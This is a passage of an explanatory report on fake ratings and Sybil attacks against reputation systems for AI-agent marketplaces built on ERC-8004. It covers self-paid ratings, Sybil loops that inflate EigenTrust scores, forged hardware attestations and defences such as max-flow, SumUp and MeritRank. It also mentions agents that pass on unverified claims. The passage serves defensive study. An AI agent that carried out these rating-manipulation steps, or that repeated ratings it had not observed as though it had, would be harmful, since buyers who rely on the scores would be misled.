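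Developers had known about the weakness for more than a decade, and Gillmor had described it in a draft standard months earlier. But hardly anyone understood the server code well enough to overhaul it, and each operator would have had to install the new version. Instead, GnuPG changed its program to ignore signatures from keyservers unless the key's owner had made them. The replacement server that both developers recommended did not distribute other people's signatures. anarc.at's *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations* (2019) advised readers to stop using keyservers altogether. These changes kept certificates usable but also discarded honest attestations.

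Gillmor (2024), in *First-Party Approved Third-Party Certifications in OpenPGP*, suggests that certificate owners approve the statements they want to keep, so that readers can safely discard the rest. This works well for statements about who owns a key, but in a marketplace, sellers would approve the praise and drop the complaints.

ERC-8004 records are also permanent, but an attacker pays a fee for each false one. At the median fee on Base, 150,000 false records would cost about $405. A buyer who averages only known reviewers' ratings can ignore them, but a website that downloads every record cannot. Limiting the download to the newest 1,000 records would let an attacker push out the honest ones, so the limit should apply to each issuer separately. A company that runs a marketplace can also delete the false records, which the keyserver operators could not do.

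### What each grade of evidence establishes

| Evidence | What it establishes | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Somebody with the key made the claim | Whether any dealing took place |
| Proof of payment | Money moved between two addresses | Whether the payer is an independent customer |
| Task record signed by both sides | Buyer and seller agree on what the seller delivered | Whether they are colluding |
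| Re-execution by a validator | Another party repeated the job and compared results | Whether the validator is honest and independent |
| Cryptographic proof | A stated program produced this output from this input | Whether the input was genuine and the output useful |
| Hardware attestation | A report with a genuine processor's key names the program that ran | Whether somebody has stolen the key |

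The grades establish different things, so they do not form a simple ranking. Even a perfect cryptographic proof that a model processed a Korean invoice does not show that the model read it correctly. A developer in the Ethereum discussion thread similarly separates what information entered the agent, which wallet belongs to it, who authorised the work and whether a proof is valid.

Almost no ERC-8004 feedback has evidence of any grade, and the contract doesn't check the payment proofs that reviewers do supply. A relying party can check that the payer was the reviewer, the recipient was the rated agent, the amount matched the price and nobody has used the same payment to support another rating. An attacker can still pass all four checks:

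1. The owner of a text-extraction provider creates a second wallet and puts one cent in it.
2. The second wallet pays the provider one cent for a page.
3. The second wallet submits a rating of 100 with the transaction number as proof.

The payment is real, but the customer and the seller are the same person, so that person keeps the cent. If the payment fee is a tenth of a cent and each rating costs the median fee on Base, forty such ratings cost about 15 cents.

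Proof of payment gives better protection against slander, because a competitor has to pay the seller it wants to harm. Forty bad ratings would cost only about 55 cents for a one-cent service, but $2,000 for a $50 service.

A task record signed by both sides adds details that a payment lacks, such as what the buyer ordered and when the seller delivered it. If the seller signs only at the end, it can refuse to sign for an unhappy customer. The seller should therefore sign when it accepts the job, as in the first Ethereum draft, where accepting a task also authorised the client's later feedback. On a company's platform, the operator can create the record from its own log of orders, deliveries and refunds.

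### Choosing and checking a validator

Under the earlier ERC-8004 draft, the agent's owner requests validation and names the validator, who replies with a number from 0 to 100. A dishonest owner could name a second identity of its own. A buyer should therefore count only validators it chose itself or that an independent party assigned. Chishti and colleagues suggest random assignment and a second independent check for important jobs.

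One developer in the Ethereum thread describes a system in which anyone can challenge a result within a set period. The two sides repeatedly narrow their disagreement to a smaller part of the computation until one step remains, which the contract checks. The loser forfeits a deposit. The developer says a computation of four billion steps would take 11 rounds. The system works when the same program and input always give the same result, but language models often give different answers to the same request, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean fraud.

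A buyer can check cheap work by having a random sample of it repeated. If the importer pays one provider $100 to process 5,000 pages, paying another to repeat 5% of them adds about $5. If 50 of the pages contain errors, the sample has about a 92% chance of including at least one. A provider that changes a single bank account number would go undetected 95% of the time, so sampling is not enough to protect payment details.

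### What the hardware attacks imply

Some processors can run a program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which is meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing the program's data. The processor signs a report identifying the running program, and the buyer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes how cloud customers use such reports to confirm that their own code ran.

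In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine could defeat this check. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they extracted the signing key from a fully updated Intel server with equipment that cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for similar equipment. With the key, they could sign false reports for unprotected programs running on any computer. They tested this on real applications and also passed checks meant to confirm that Nvidia's protected hardware was in use.

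Intel and AMD do not promise that these products will prevent physical attacks. That may be reasonable in a guarded data centre, but a seller in an open marketplace may own the machine and have a motive to attack it. With one stolen key, the seller can produce any number of false reports. At two cents a page, the seller would have to sell 50,000 pages to recover $1,000 spent on the attack, but redirecting one $40,000 invoice would cover it many times over.

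Buyers therefore need to know who holds the machine as well as what it reports. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that a trusted organisation sign a certificate for the unique number of each processor it manages. The buyer checks that this number matches the one in the hardware report, and the organisation can revoke its certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. In tests of a prototype on Intel systems, the extra check took about five milliseconds. The tests measured speed rather than security, which depends on attackers having no physical access to the organisation's machines.

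Physical custody is not always enough either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret behind the signing keys on one generation of AMD server processors. A buyer should treat a hardware report as one piece of evidence, check which processor models have known weaknesses, and require a second grade of evidence for expensive work.

### Repeated claims and shared sources

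Errors spread when a trusted agent repeats what an untrusted one told it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists 193 threats. In one, an agent takes the wrong customer number from a conversation and passes it on. The next agent assumes the number is correct and opens the wrong account. An AI model drafted the catalogue and a specialist reviewed it, so it is useful for planning checks but doesn't measure how often each problem occurs.

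An agent may repeat a rating without having observed the work. For example, a trading partner's agent might read an unknown reviewer's score of 95 and issue its own rating of 95 under the partner's key. An importer that trusts the partner then gives the rating full weight, although the partner has never used the provider. To prevent this, issuers should state whether they observed the work or are repeating somebody else's claim, and attach the original if they are repeating it. The importer can then give the repeated rating no more weight than the original. Some issuers will leave out the source, but they will have no task record to show that they observed the work.

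Repetition also makes weak evidence look strong. Suppose half of all providers are good, and a reviewer endorses 90% of good providers and 30% of bad ones. One endorsement makes a good provider three times as likely as a bad one, which raises the probability from 50% to 75%. Five independent endorsements multiply the odds by three each time:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

The probability that the provider is good is then 243 ÷ 244, or 99.6%. If four of the reviewers copied the first, it is 75%, the same as after one review.

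Sources can also be partly dependent, for instance when two validators use the same language model and make some of the same mistakes. If n ratings have equal variance and the correlation between each pair is ρ, their average is only as precise as that of this many independent ratings:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Forty ratings with a correlation of 0.5 between them carry about as much information as two independent ratings. A marketplace will rarely know the correlation, so it is safer to group attestations that share a principal, an evidence file, a payment or an original source, and count each group once.

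Matching text can suggest a shared source. The comment about agent 9382 also appears word for word in a record from the day before about agent 1380 on Base. QuickNode displays that record with the same score of 100. One person may have written both comments, or two people may have used the same template, but in either case the text adds no information about either agent.

### An acceptance policy for two tasks

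The importer pays two cents each to extract text from catalogue pages and supplier invoices. A mistake on a catalogue page means a wrong product description, but a wrong bank account number from an invoice could cost $40,000. The policy therefore has to depend on the possible loss rather than the price. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Rule | Catalogue pages | Supplier invoices |
|---|---|---|
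| Accepted issuers | Anyone, but all unknown issuers together count as one source | Only issuers whose principals the importer has verified |
| Independent sources needed | Two | Three |
| Scope | Text extraction | Invoices in the same language |
| Maximum age | One year | 90 days, and no older than the last change of owner |
| Minimum evidence | Proof of payment to the provider | Task record signed by both sides, with a result that an independent validator has checked |
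| Hardware attestation | Optional | Extra evidence only, and only if a trusted organisation holds the machine |
| Revocation check | Once a day | Immediately before each order, which waits if the check fails |
| Comments and responses | The agent never reads them | A person may read them outside the agent |
| Check on the work | Repeat 5% of pages | Confirm every new or changed bank account with the supplier by a known phone number |

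Under the catalogue policy, a provider with forty self-paid ratings of 100 fails because its ratings count as one source. The provider with ratings of 80, 85 and 90 from the importer's trading partners has three sources if each partner can show a payment and formed its own opinion. The scoring rule then determines whether an average of 85 is good enough.

The same provider might fail the invoice policy. If one partner bought only catalogue pages and another left its rating two years ago, only one usable source remains. The importer could then test the provider on old invoices whose correct account numbers it already knows, after removing anything confidential. A successful test would be direct evidence of the provider's accuracy, but a dishonest provider could behave well during the test, so the importer would still phone suppliers to check new account numbers.

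## Scores that are the same for every user

After a relying party decides which attestations to accept, it needs a scoring rule to combine them. Averages and medians give a rating from a long-established customs broker the same weight as one from a week-old account. PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, weights each endorsement by the endorser's standing. EigenTrust applies the same idea to trust between people or programs. Both usually produce global scores, which are the same for every user.

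### How EigenTrust calculates a score

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, presents a method designed for file-sharing networks, where malicious users were offering fake files. Each participant first scores every other participant by subtracting its unsatisfactory dealings with them from its satisfactory ones. It replaces negative scores with zero, then divides each score by the sum of all its scores so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. A buyer that scores one provider 9 and another 1 gives them 90% and 10% of its trust. Without the division, an attacker could declare a trust of one million in an accomplice.

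The scores are the solution to this equation:

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

- **t** is the list of scores, one for each participant, which add up to 1.
- **C** is a table of trust. The entry in row i and column j is the share of participant i's trust that goes to participant j.
- **Cᵀ** is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, so that each participant adds up the trust it receives.
- **p** is the starting trust. It is divided among the trusted seeds, the participants that the designer assumes to be honest, and is zero for everyone else.
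- **a** is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the starting trust has compared with endorsements.

For a single participant, the equation means:

score = (1 − a) × (sum of each endorser's score × the share of its trust given to this participant) + a × starting trust

Because everyone's score depends on everyone else's, a computer starts with t equal to p, puts those numbers into the right-hand side of the equation to get a new list, and repeats this with each new list until the numbers stop changing. If a participant endorses nobody, the calculation passes its trust to the seeds. When Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network of 1,000 participants, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

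A participant's score is the fraction of time that a visitor would spend there while following endorsements at random from one participant to the next. At each step, the visitor has a probability a of jumping back to a seed instead. The original PageRank used the same walk over web links, except that the visitor jumped to a random page, so every page was in effect a small seed.

### A loop between two identities

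Suppose a customs broker, A, is the only seed, and a = 0.15. A gives 90% of its trust to one text-extraction provider, B, and 10% to another, M. Both providers also buy from A and give it all their trust.

| | A | B | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After one round | 0.150 | 0.765 | 0.085 |
| After two rounds | 0.873 | 0.115 | 0.013 |
| After three rounds | 0.258 | 0.667 | 0.074 |
| Settled | 0.541 | 0.414 | 0.046 |

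The early scores swing widely because, in such a small market, trust keeps passing back and forth between A and its two suppliers. After about 24 rounds, M's score is within 0.001 of its final value.

M now creates one Sybil identity. M gives all its trust to the Sybil, and the Sybil gives all its trust to M.

| | A | B | M | Sybil | M and Sybil together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M trusts A | 0.541 | 0.414 | 0.046 | None | 0.046 |
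| M and its Sybil trust only each other | 0.429 | 0.328 | 0.131 | 0.112 | 0.243 |

M's score has almost tripled, although no new customer has endorsed it. M would now outrank an honest provider that had earned three times as much of A's trust as M and returned its own trust to A. The two ratings in the loop would cost about half a cent at the median fee on Base. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) reports that the same trick can often multiply a web page's PageRank by three or four.

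With the loop, a visitor who reaches M bounces between M and the Sybil until the next jump instead of going straight back to A. Each return to M counts towards M's score, so the score rises.

### What limits the loop

Let T be the combined score of a group that contains no seed and gives all its trust to its own members. Let I be the inflow, the amount of score that reaches the group from outside in each round. The group keeps a share (1 − a) of its own score each round and adds the inflow, so once the scores settle:

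T = (1 − a)T + I

T = I ÷ a

If nobody outside the group endorses a member, the inflow I and the group's total trust T are both zero, regardless of the group's size. A single attack edge makes both positive. In the example, A gives M a tenth of its trust, so the inflow is 0.85 × 0.1 × 0.429, or about 0.0365. Dividing by 0.15 gives 0.243, the combined trust of M and its Sybil. A group that gives some of its trust to outsiders holds less, so I ÷ a is the most that any group without a seed can hold.

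More Sybils would not help M here. If M had fifty Sybils that exchanged trust only with M, their scores would total 0.112 and M's would still be 0.131. In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman (2007) found that the number did matter in a simulated market, where fifty Sybils more than doubled an attacker's score. The likely reason is that when an attacker also endorses real trading partners, some visitors leave through those endorsements, and extra Sybils make that less likely.

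An operator can shrink the multiplier by raising a. When a is 0.15, a closed group can hold up to 6.7 times its inflow, but when a is 0.5, it can hold at most twice its inflow. A higher value also keeps trust closer to the seeds, which disadvantages sellers without close links to a seed.

The operator should also check how easily an attacker can earn an endorsement from a seed. Because EigenTrust divides the trust scores each participant gives by their total, M gets 10% of A's trust for a single good two-cent job if A has had only nine other good dealings. If A had had 999 others, the same job would give M 0.1%. Seeds with a long trading history are therefore much harder to exploit than inactive seeds with excellent credentials.

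To remove the reward for loops, Hopcroft and Sheldon propose scoring a participant by the probability that a visitor who starts at a seed reaches that participant before the next jump. Only the first arrival counts, so the score does not depend on where the participant sends visitors afterwards. M's score by this measure is 0.243 with or without the Sybil. M can still lower B's score from 0.825 to 0.765 by trapping visitors who would otherwise have gone on to B. But Hopcroft and Sheldon prove that a participant cannot overtake anyone with at least twice its score just by changing its own endorsements.

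### The Cheng–Friedman theorem

Changing the formula may not fix EigenTrust's weakness to loops. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that a large class of formulas cannot be made safe. Loiseau's lecture notes, *Network Economics* (2016), set out the conditions, based on the textbook chapter *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011).

A reputation function takes a graph and gives every participant a score. The function is symmetric if relabelling the participants only moves the scores to the new labels. An attacker can split its identity into any number of identities, link them to each other in any way, and divide the trust it receives from others among them, but it cannot increase that trust. In the theorem, a function is Sybilproof if no such split lets any of the attacker's identities score at least as high as a participant who ranked above the attacker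 before the split.

The theorem is that no non-trivial symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof. A trivial function gives everybody the same score in every graph, so nobody can manipulate it, but it is also useless.

The proof works by copying:

1. Take a graph in which some participant, B, has the highest score and the attacker, M, has a lower one.
2. M creates a Sybil copy of every participant, including B, and reproduces every link between them. No honest participant has to endorse any of the copies.
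3. The graph now consists of two identical halves. Exchanging every participant with its copy leaves the graph unchanged, so a symmetric function must give B and the copy of B the same score.
4. M controls the copy of B, so one of M's identities now ranks as high as the best original participant.

Copying a whole market may be inexpensive on an open registry. Reproducing all 122,798 feedback records that Xiong and colleagues found on Base would cost about $330 at the median fee, plus the cost of registering the copied agents and funding the copied reviewers. An attacker usually needs much less than a full copy. Loiseau gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which every symmetric function fails on some graph even if the attacker can add only one identity.

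*Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton et al., 2018) uses the same duplication to measure how much an attacker can gain. If the scores in the two halves add up to 1, at least one half holds 0.5 or more, and a formula based only on the graph cannot distinguish the original from the copy. An attacker can therefore capture half of all the reputation in a market without taking over any existing account. The original PageRank does worse because it treats every participant as a small seed. Under the formula T = I ÷ a, a closed group with no inflow scores zero, but with these seeds the group also receives starting trust for each member. An attacker who adds 900 identities to a market of 100 then holds 90% of the total score.

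The theorem covers only functions whose sole input is the graph. A scoring rule can fall outside it by using something the attacker cannot copy, such as a verified company register, the date an account first appeared, or a list of trusted seeds. The theorem also does not show that every attack on every graph succeeds, or what resources an attack requires.

### How seeds break the symmetry

When M copies the market in the example, it also copies A. The copy of A is not on the seed list, so it starts with zero trust. The two halves are therefore no longer interchangeable, and since nobody in the original half endorses anyone in the copied half, everyone in the copied half scores zero.

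Sources disagree on whether a fixed seed list makes EigenTrust asymmetric. Traupman calls any fixed seed list symmetric because every buyer's query uses the same one, and concludes that the theorem applies. Under the definition in Loiseau's notes, the theorem does not apply, because swapping the names of a seed and a non-seed would change the scores. The disagreement has little practical effect, since a function the theorem doesn't cover can still be unsafe, and the loop between M and its Sybil shows that EigenTrust with a trusted seed can still be manipulated. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) repeats the usual conclusion that some asymmetric functions are proof against Sybils. Cheng and Friedman's own examples of such functions calculate scores from flows of trust through the graph.

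### Choosing the seeds

Whoever picks the seeds decides where all the trust in the market comes from. Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers, and say that none may belong to a malicious group. They leave open how to choose the seeds. On a company's platform the operator would choose them, and on an open registry whichever website or service calculates the scores does.

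Seeds also receive large scores themselves. If a is 0.15 and there is only one seed, that seed holds at least 15% of all reputation, even if its own work is poor. In a market of 10,000 sellers, that is at least 1,500 times the average. The operator should therefore either choose seeds that don't compete for the business the score directs or leave seeds out of the ranking.

Kamvar and colleagues point out that the list of seeds can stay secret, since only the seeds need to know they are on it. Secrecy makes seeds harder to bribe, but it prevents sellers from checking whether the operator has favoured its friends. An operator could reasonably keep the names private, publish the selection criteria, and have an outside auditor confirm that the seeds meet them.

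### When a seed is dishonest

Suppose there are k seeds with equal starting trust and an attacker gains control of one. The seed then gives all its trust to the attacker's group, which keeps it. The group's combined score becomes:

T = 1 ÷ k + I ÷ a

Here I is what honest participants still give the group. An attacker who steals one seed's key gets at least 20% of all the reputation in the market if there are five seeds, and all of it if there is only one.

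Adding seeds reduces the damage when one is compromised but gives attackers more targets. If every seed has a 5% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others, a market with one seed has a 5% chance of losing control of its scores entirely, while a market with ten has about a 40% chance of losing control of at least a tenth of them. The expected loss is the same. Most operators should prefer the smaller, more frequent losses, since they can remove a bad seed and recalculate.

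A bribed seed is harder to spot than a stolen one because it can keep behaving well. In the example, A could sell M a tenth of its trust, and the graph would look the same as if M had earned it. Seeds can also exploit their position by creating Sybils. In Traupman's simulations, a seed's Sybils scored about nine times as high as other participants' Sybils, and creating them lowered the seed's own score by roughly 5%. The seed could then use the Sybils to cheat customers and discard each one when complaints came in.

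Seeds (pre-trusted users) can also abuse their position to slander competitors. *Flow-based reputation* (2012) simulated attempts to lower a target's score and found that the countermeasure failed completely when the attacker was a seed. Having more honest seeds made Sybil attacks less effective.

One way to rely less on any single seed is to calculate separate scores from each seed and give every participant the lowest of its results. Farach-Colton and colleagues analyse this method, which they say Google used. It corrects the inflated scores around each seed, provided the seeds are spread out and visitors mix quickly through the graph. Their guarantee against manipulation weakens as the number of seeds grows, and it assumes that every seed is honest. A dishonest seed cannot raise M's score above what the other seeds support, but it can reduce honest sellers' scores to zero by giving them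 no trust, directly or through others. Taking the median result from three or more seeds would prevent a single seed from doing either.

### Newcomers and distant sellers

In EigenTrust, a seller's score is zero until a chain of endorsements from a seed reaches it, and the trust shrinks at every step along the chain. Suppose the seed and each firm after it pass on 85% of their scores, split equally among ten firms. A seller three steps from the seed with one endorsement then gets 0.85³ × 0.1³, or about 0.06%, of the seed's score.

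The choice of seeds can exclude good sellers for reasons unrelated to quality. If all the seeds are European logistics firms, an excellent Korean text-extraction service with hundreds of satisfied customers in Seoul may have a score close to zero. A relying party cannot tell this seller from a bad one by its score, because EigenTrust treats poor experiences and no experience alike.

Kamvar and colleagues tried to help newcomers by sending 10% of requests to participants with a score of zero. They acknowledge that an attacker can flood this pool with new identities. If 990 Sybils join ten honest newcomers, the attacker receives about 99% of the reserved requests, and the newcomers share the other 1%, which is 0.1% of all requests. A reserve for newcomers therefore needs a limit on identities, such as an entry fee.

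### Does EigenTrust make collusion harmless?

Some vendors present EigenTrust as a solution to fake ratings on ERC-8004. In *What Ethereum's agent identity standard deliberately leaves open*, OlegB promotes Agent Veil Protocol, a service that applies EigenTrust to the registry's feedback. OlegB claims that if 50 agents vouch for each other but no one outside the group trusts them, their effect on the global score is "mathematically zero".

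That claim is correct for a closed group if the starting trust goes only to seeds outside it. But real attackers are unlikely to stay in a closed group, because one good two-cent job can give them an attack edge. The claim is also wrong if the service spreads starting trust over all participants, as the original PageRank did. So a buyer should ask any such vendor who the seeds are and what value of *a* it uses. OlegB warns that a single company that controls the scoring would be a new gatekeeper, but whoever chooses the seeds has much the same power. The post also lists Sybil analysis and collusion detection as separate parts of the service, which would be unnecessary if EigenTrust alone made collusion harmless.

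The original experiments support a more limited conclusion. When 40% of participants formed a malicious group that offered only fake files, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Members of this group never did anything to earn an honest participant's trust, so they had almost no attack edges. Kamvar and colleagues also tested groups that did:

- **Mixed behaviour.** Attackers who supplied real files half the time had the greatest effect, and 28% of all downloads were then fake.
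- **Division of labour.** Some attackers supplied only real files and passed the trust they earned to accomplices who supplied only fake ones. About 400 real uploads were enough to achieve 5,000 fake downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when every attacker mixed the two.

Traupman calls the claims of resistance to collusion false, citing tests in which every member of a group that praised each other gained rank. His results are compatible with those of Kamvar and colleagues, who measured something different. EigenTrust can greatly reduce the number of bad transactions while still giving colluders higher scores than they deserve.

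EigenTrust gives almost no protection against rare but expensive fraud. Kamvar and colleagues say that it does not address an attacker who sends a virus once in every hundred requests. A provider that reads 99 invoices correctly and changes the bank account number on one still has an excellent record of 98 net good dealings (99 good minus one bad), even if the altered invoice cost an importer $40,000.

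On ERC-8004 data, EigenTrust would mostly reproduce the seeds' opinions. Trust can spread beyond a seed's direct contacts only if those contacts also endorse others, but OB-David found that registered agents on Ethereum rarely rate each other and that most feedback comes from ordinary wallets. Hardly anyone endorses those wallets, so their scores would be zero and their ratings would carry no weight. A service could connect the graph better by adding payments, or by linking each agent to the wallets its owner uses to buy from others, but attackers could add payments and wallets too.

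### When a global score is still sensible

A global score is most useful for deciding which sellers to look at first. A marketplace's search page needs a default order, and many buyers are too new to have the past dealings that a personalised order requires. A single calculation can serve every buyer, and sellers can see the same score as their customers, which makes errors easier to notice and dispute.

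The case for giving every user the same scores is stronger on a company's platform. Cheng and Friedman's theorem applies to companies and blockchains alike if their scores depend only on the graph, but a company usually has other information. For example, it could divide the starting trust among 2,000 businesses whose ownership it has checked. An attacker who got ten shell companies onto that list would start with only about 0.5% of the trust. The company can also remove a dishonest business from the list and recalculate everyone's score the same day.

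On an open registry, a global score is reasonable if an identifiable organisation chooses the seeds, explains how it chose them and replaces them when necessary. Without seeds, anyone who can afford the fees for enough new identities can manipulate the ranking.

EigenTrust scores are less suitable for a rule such as the importer's threshold of 90. They add up to 1 across the whole market, so a seller's score can fall just because other sellers have joined. They also tend to rise with the number of transactions, so a busy seller with many complaints can outrank a careful one with few customers. Traupman suggests comparing each participant with the best scorers who have a similar number of ratings. In his simulated markets, this separated honest from dishonest traders well enough to use a fixed threshold. Creating Sybils also did not raise the adjusted scores of attackers who were not seeds.

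However, limiting the score does not limit what an attacker can take. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of PageRank, where a score can never exceed 1 but an attacker with one Sybil can still obtain an unlimited amount of work from others in return for a limited amount of its own. A marketplace could therefore use the global score to put ten text-extraction providers on the importer's shortlist, and let the importer decide from its own records which of them may read its invoices.

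## Scores computed from each user's own dealings

The importer's own records show which firms it has paid and been satisfied with. A personalised score starts from those dealings and works outward through the graph. To fool the importer, an attacker needs a connection to a firm the importer deals with. The scoring rule determines how much the attacker can gain from each such connection.

### Maximum flow and minimum cut

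Suppose the importer has done $10 of satisfactory business with a customs broker and $6 with a carrier. The broker has done $3 of satisfactory business with M, a text-extraction provider the importer doesn't know, and the carrier has done $2. One way to score M is to treat each link as a pipe, with the amount of business as its capacity, and to calculate the maximum flow, which is the most that could pass from the importer to M. Here $3 can pass through the broker and $2 through the carrier, so M scores 5.

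A cut is a set of links whose removal would separate the importer from M. Any flow from the importer to M has to cross every cut, so it cannot exceed the capacity of the smallest one.

| Links in the cut | Combined capacity |
|---|---|
| Importer to broker, importer to carrier | 10 + 6 = 16 |
| Importer to broker, carrier to M | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| Broker to M, importer to carrier | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| Broker to M, carrier to M | 3 + 2 = 5 |

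The minimum cut is the cut with the smallest capacity, which is 5 in this graph. The maximum flow always equals the capacity of the minimum cut, by the max-flow min-cut theorem.

M now creates 1,000 Sybil identities and links them to itself and each other with millions of dollars of fake business. The links from the broker and the carrier are still the only attack edges, and any flow to M or a Sybil has to cross them, so none of the 1,001 identities can score more than 5. The loop between M and a Sybil that almost tripled M's EigenTrust score has no effect here, because moving trust in a circle doesn't bring in more from outside. Cheng and Friedman's theorem about symmetric functions does not apply, since the calculation treats the importer differently from everyone else.

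The importer's own dealings also limit M's score. If the importer had done only $1 of business with the broker and $1 with the carrier, M could score no more than 2, however much the two firms had spent with M.

### SumUp: about one false vote per attack edge

Maximum flow can also limit how many false ratings a buyer counts. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) presents SumUp, a system for websites whose users vote on articles or videos. Somebody the site trusts, or each user separately, acts as the vote collector. SumUp looks for a path of trust links from the collector to each voter, and each vote uses one unit of capacity on every link along its path.

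If every link could carry one vote, an attacker with ten attack edges could cast at most ten votes, regardless of how many Sybils it had. But a collector with only two trust links could then receive only two votes in total. SumUp solves this by giving links near the collector more capacity:

1. The collector starts with a number of tickets, say six, and divides them among its links. With two trading partners, each partner receives three.
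2. Each partner keeps one ticket and divides the others among its own links to participants further out. With two such links, each link gets one ticket.
3. The process continues until the tickets run out. Each link can then carry one vote for every ticket that passed along it, plus one more.

Each link beyond the last ticket can carry only one vote, so an attack edge there lets through at most one false vote. SumUp starts with 100 tickets and keeps doubling that number as long as the number of votes it collects is more than half the number of tickets.

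Tran and colleagues prove that the expected number of false votes SumUp accepts per attack edge is only slightly above one. The proof assumes a large, well-connected network, far fewer voters than members, and randomly placed attack edges. In tests with 100 attack edges on networks from YouTube and Flickr and on an artificial network, SumUp accepted at most 100 false votes on average. It also collected more than 90% of honest votes when fewer than 1% of honest users voted. An earlier method, SybilLimit, would accept 10 to 30 false votes per attack edge in a network of a million users.

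The guarantee is weaker in a small market. The chance that some attack edge falls inside the area the tickets reach is at most about:

(number of attack edges × number of tickets) ÷ number of members

With 100 attack edges and 200 tickets, this limit is about 4% in the YouTube network of 446,000 users. ERC-8004 had only 3,073 reviewers on Base in mid-May, so ten attack edges and 100 tickets would give a limit of about 33%. Attackers also choose their targets, and an attacker that gets next to the collector can cast a large share of all the votes. To counter this, SumUp lets the collector report false votes, which lowers the capacity of the links that carried them and eventually removes those links. An honest voter behind a removed link may temporarily lose its vote.

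The bound also doesn't limit how many attack edges an attacker can obtain. Tran and colleagues assume that trust links are hard to get because they reflect friendships outside the site. In a marketplace, a single good two-cent job might create one, so an attacker could get 100 attack edges and be paid $2 for the work. A marketplace that used SumUp would need to require more business than that, perhaps $50 over several months, before recording a trust link.

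### One identity's score or the total for all of them

Researchers seem to disagree about whether scores based on maximum flow resist Sybils. Cheng and Friedman (2005) showed that some such scores are Sybil-proof. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a simple Sybil attack on maximum flow in which the attacker gains more with every identity they add.

Both results are correct because they measure different things. As Stannat and colleagues explain, Cheng and Friedman ask whether any single identity can score higher, or overtake a participant that used to rank above the attacker. Under maximum flow, no identity can do either. Nasrulin and colleagues add up the scores of all the attacker's identities. In the example, M scores 5, and a Sybil that M endorses strongly enough also scores 5, because each identity's score is calculated separately with the graph's full capacity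 available. With 50 Sybils, the total is 51 × 5 = 255.

The importer's use of the scores determines which result matters. If it gives one order to the highest scorer, M's Sybils cannot win an order that M would have lost outright. If it offers every provider a trial order worth that provider's score in dollars, the attacker can collect $255 instead of $5. If it shortlists the top ten and M ranks second, eight of M's Sybils can tie with M and fill the remaining places, pushing out honest providers that score 4.

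SumUp avoids this by sending all the votes through the same links at once, so the Sybils have to share the capacity of the attack edges. A marketplace could do the same with its shortlist, so that each attack edge supports only one place.

### MeritRank's attacks and decay rules

Nasrulin and colleagues argue that a reputation system for an open network cannot be free of trusted parties, applicable to any kind of contribution, and fully resistant to Sybils. They offer this as a conjecture rather than a theorem. MeritRank therefore tolerates Sybils and aims to keep what they gain within a fixed multiple of what the attacker has earned by honest work. The paper describes three attacks, each effective against a different kind of personalised score:

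| Attack | What the attacker builds | Score it works against |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle | M and a Sybil that endorse each other heavily | PageRank from the buyer's position, which counts every visit |
| Serial | A chain in which M endorses one Sybil, which endorses the next | Hitting time, which counts only a visitor's first arrival |
| Parallel | Many Sybils that M endorses directly | Maximum flow |

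MeritRank responds with several adjustments. The simplest divides each participant's endorsements by their total, as EigenTrust does, so that M's parallel Sybils must share its trust.

Transitivity decay ends a visitor's walk with probability α at every step. If M is the only way into a chain of Sybils, the first Sybil gets a share (1 − α) of M's hitting-time score, the next gets (1 − α)², and so on. Even an endless chain then adds up to no more than:

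(1 − α) ÷ α times M's own score

With α at 0.15, a chain can be worth 5.7 times M's score. With α at 0.4, the value used in most of the tests, it is worth at most 1.5 times M's score. The same decay lowers the scores of honest sellers several steps away.

Connectivity decay penalises a participant whom the buyer can reach only through one intermediary, since Sybils usually hide behind a single identity. If more than a chosen share of the walks to a participant pass through the same intermediary, the participant's score is multiplied by (1 − β). If β is 0.5, M's Sybils lose half their scores, but so does an honest newcomer whose only customer so far is the carrier. The paper gives β = 0 as the value that eliminates the attacker's gain. This must be a mistake, because the formula leaves scores unchanged when β = 0.

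Epoch decay reduces old reputation by a fixed share each period to try to keep an attacker from profiting for long from one old connection.

Nasrulin and colleagues tested these rules on almost three years of forum activity at MakerDAO, an organisation that runs a digital currency and lets its members vote on proposals. The graph had 2,057 participants and 35,853 links, made from posts, likes, replies and votes. The simulated attacker was one of the ten members with the highest reputation and added Sybils every week after week 20.

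Transitivity decay limited the attacker's gain for all three kinds of score, and more tightly for those based on random walks than for maximum flow. Connectivity decay reduced the gain further and changed the other scores less. Epoch decay helped the attacker, who gained least when the researchers switched it off. Epoch decay gives newer endorsements more weight, and an attacker can create new Sybils every week. A marketplace that ignores ratings more than 90 days old runs a similar risk if anyone can write new ones for a fraction of a cent.

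This is a demanding test because the attacker was one of the ten highest-ranked members, and the scores started from those ten. The comparison of usefulness is less convincing because the researchers measured how far each rule moved the scores from their undecayed values, which does not show whether either set of scores identified the best contributors.

### How much vouching a marketplace can allow

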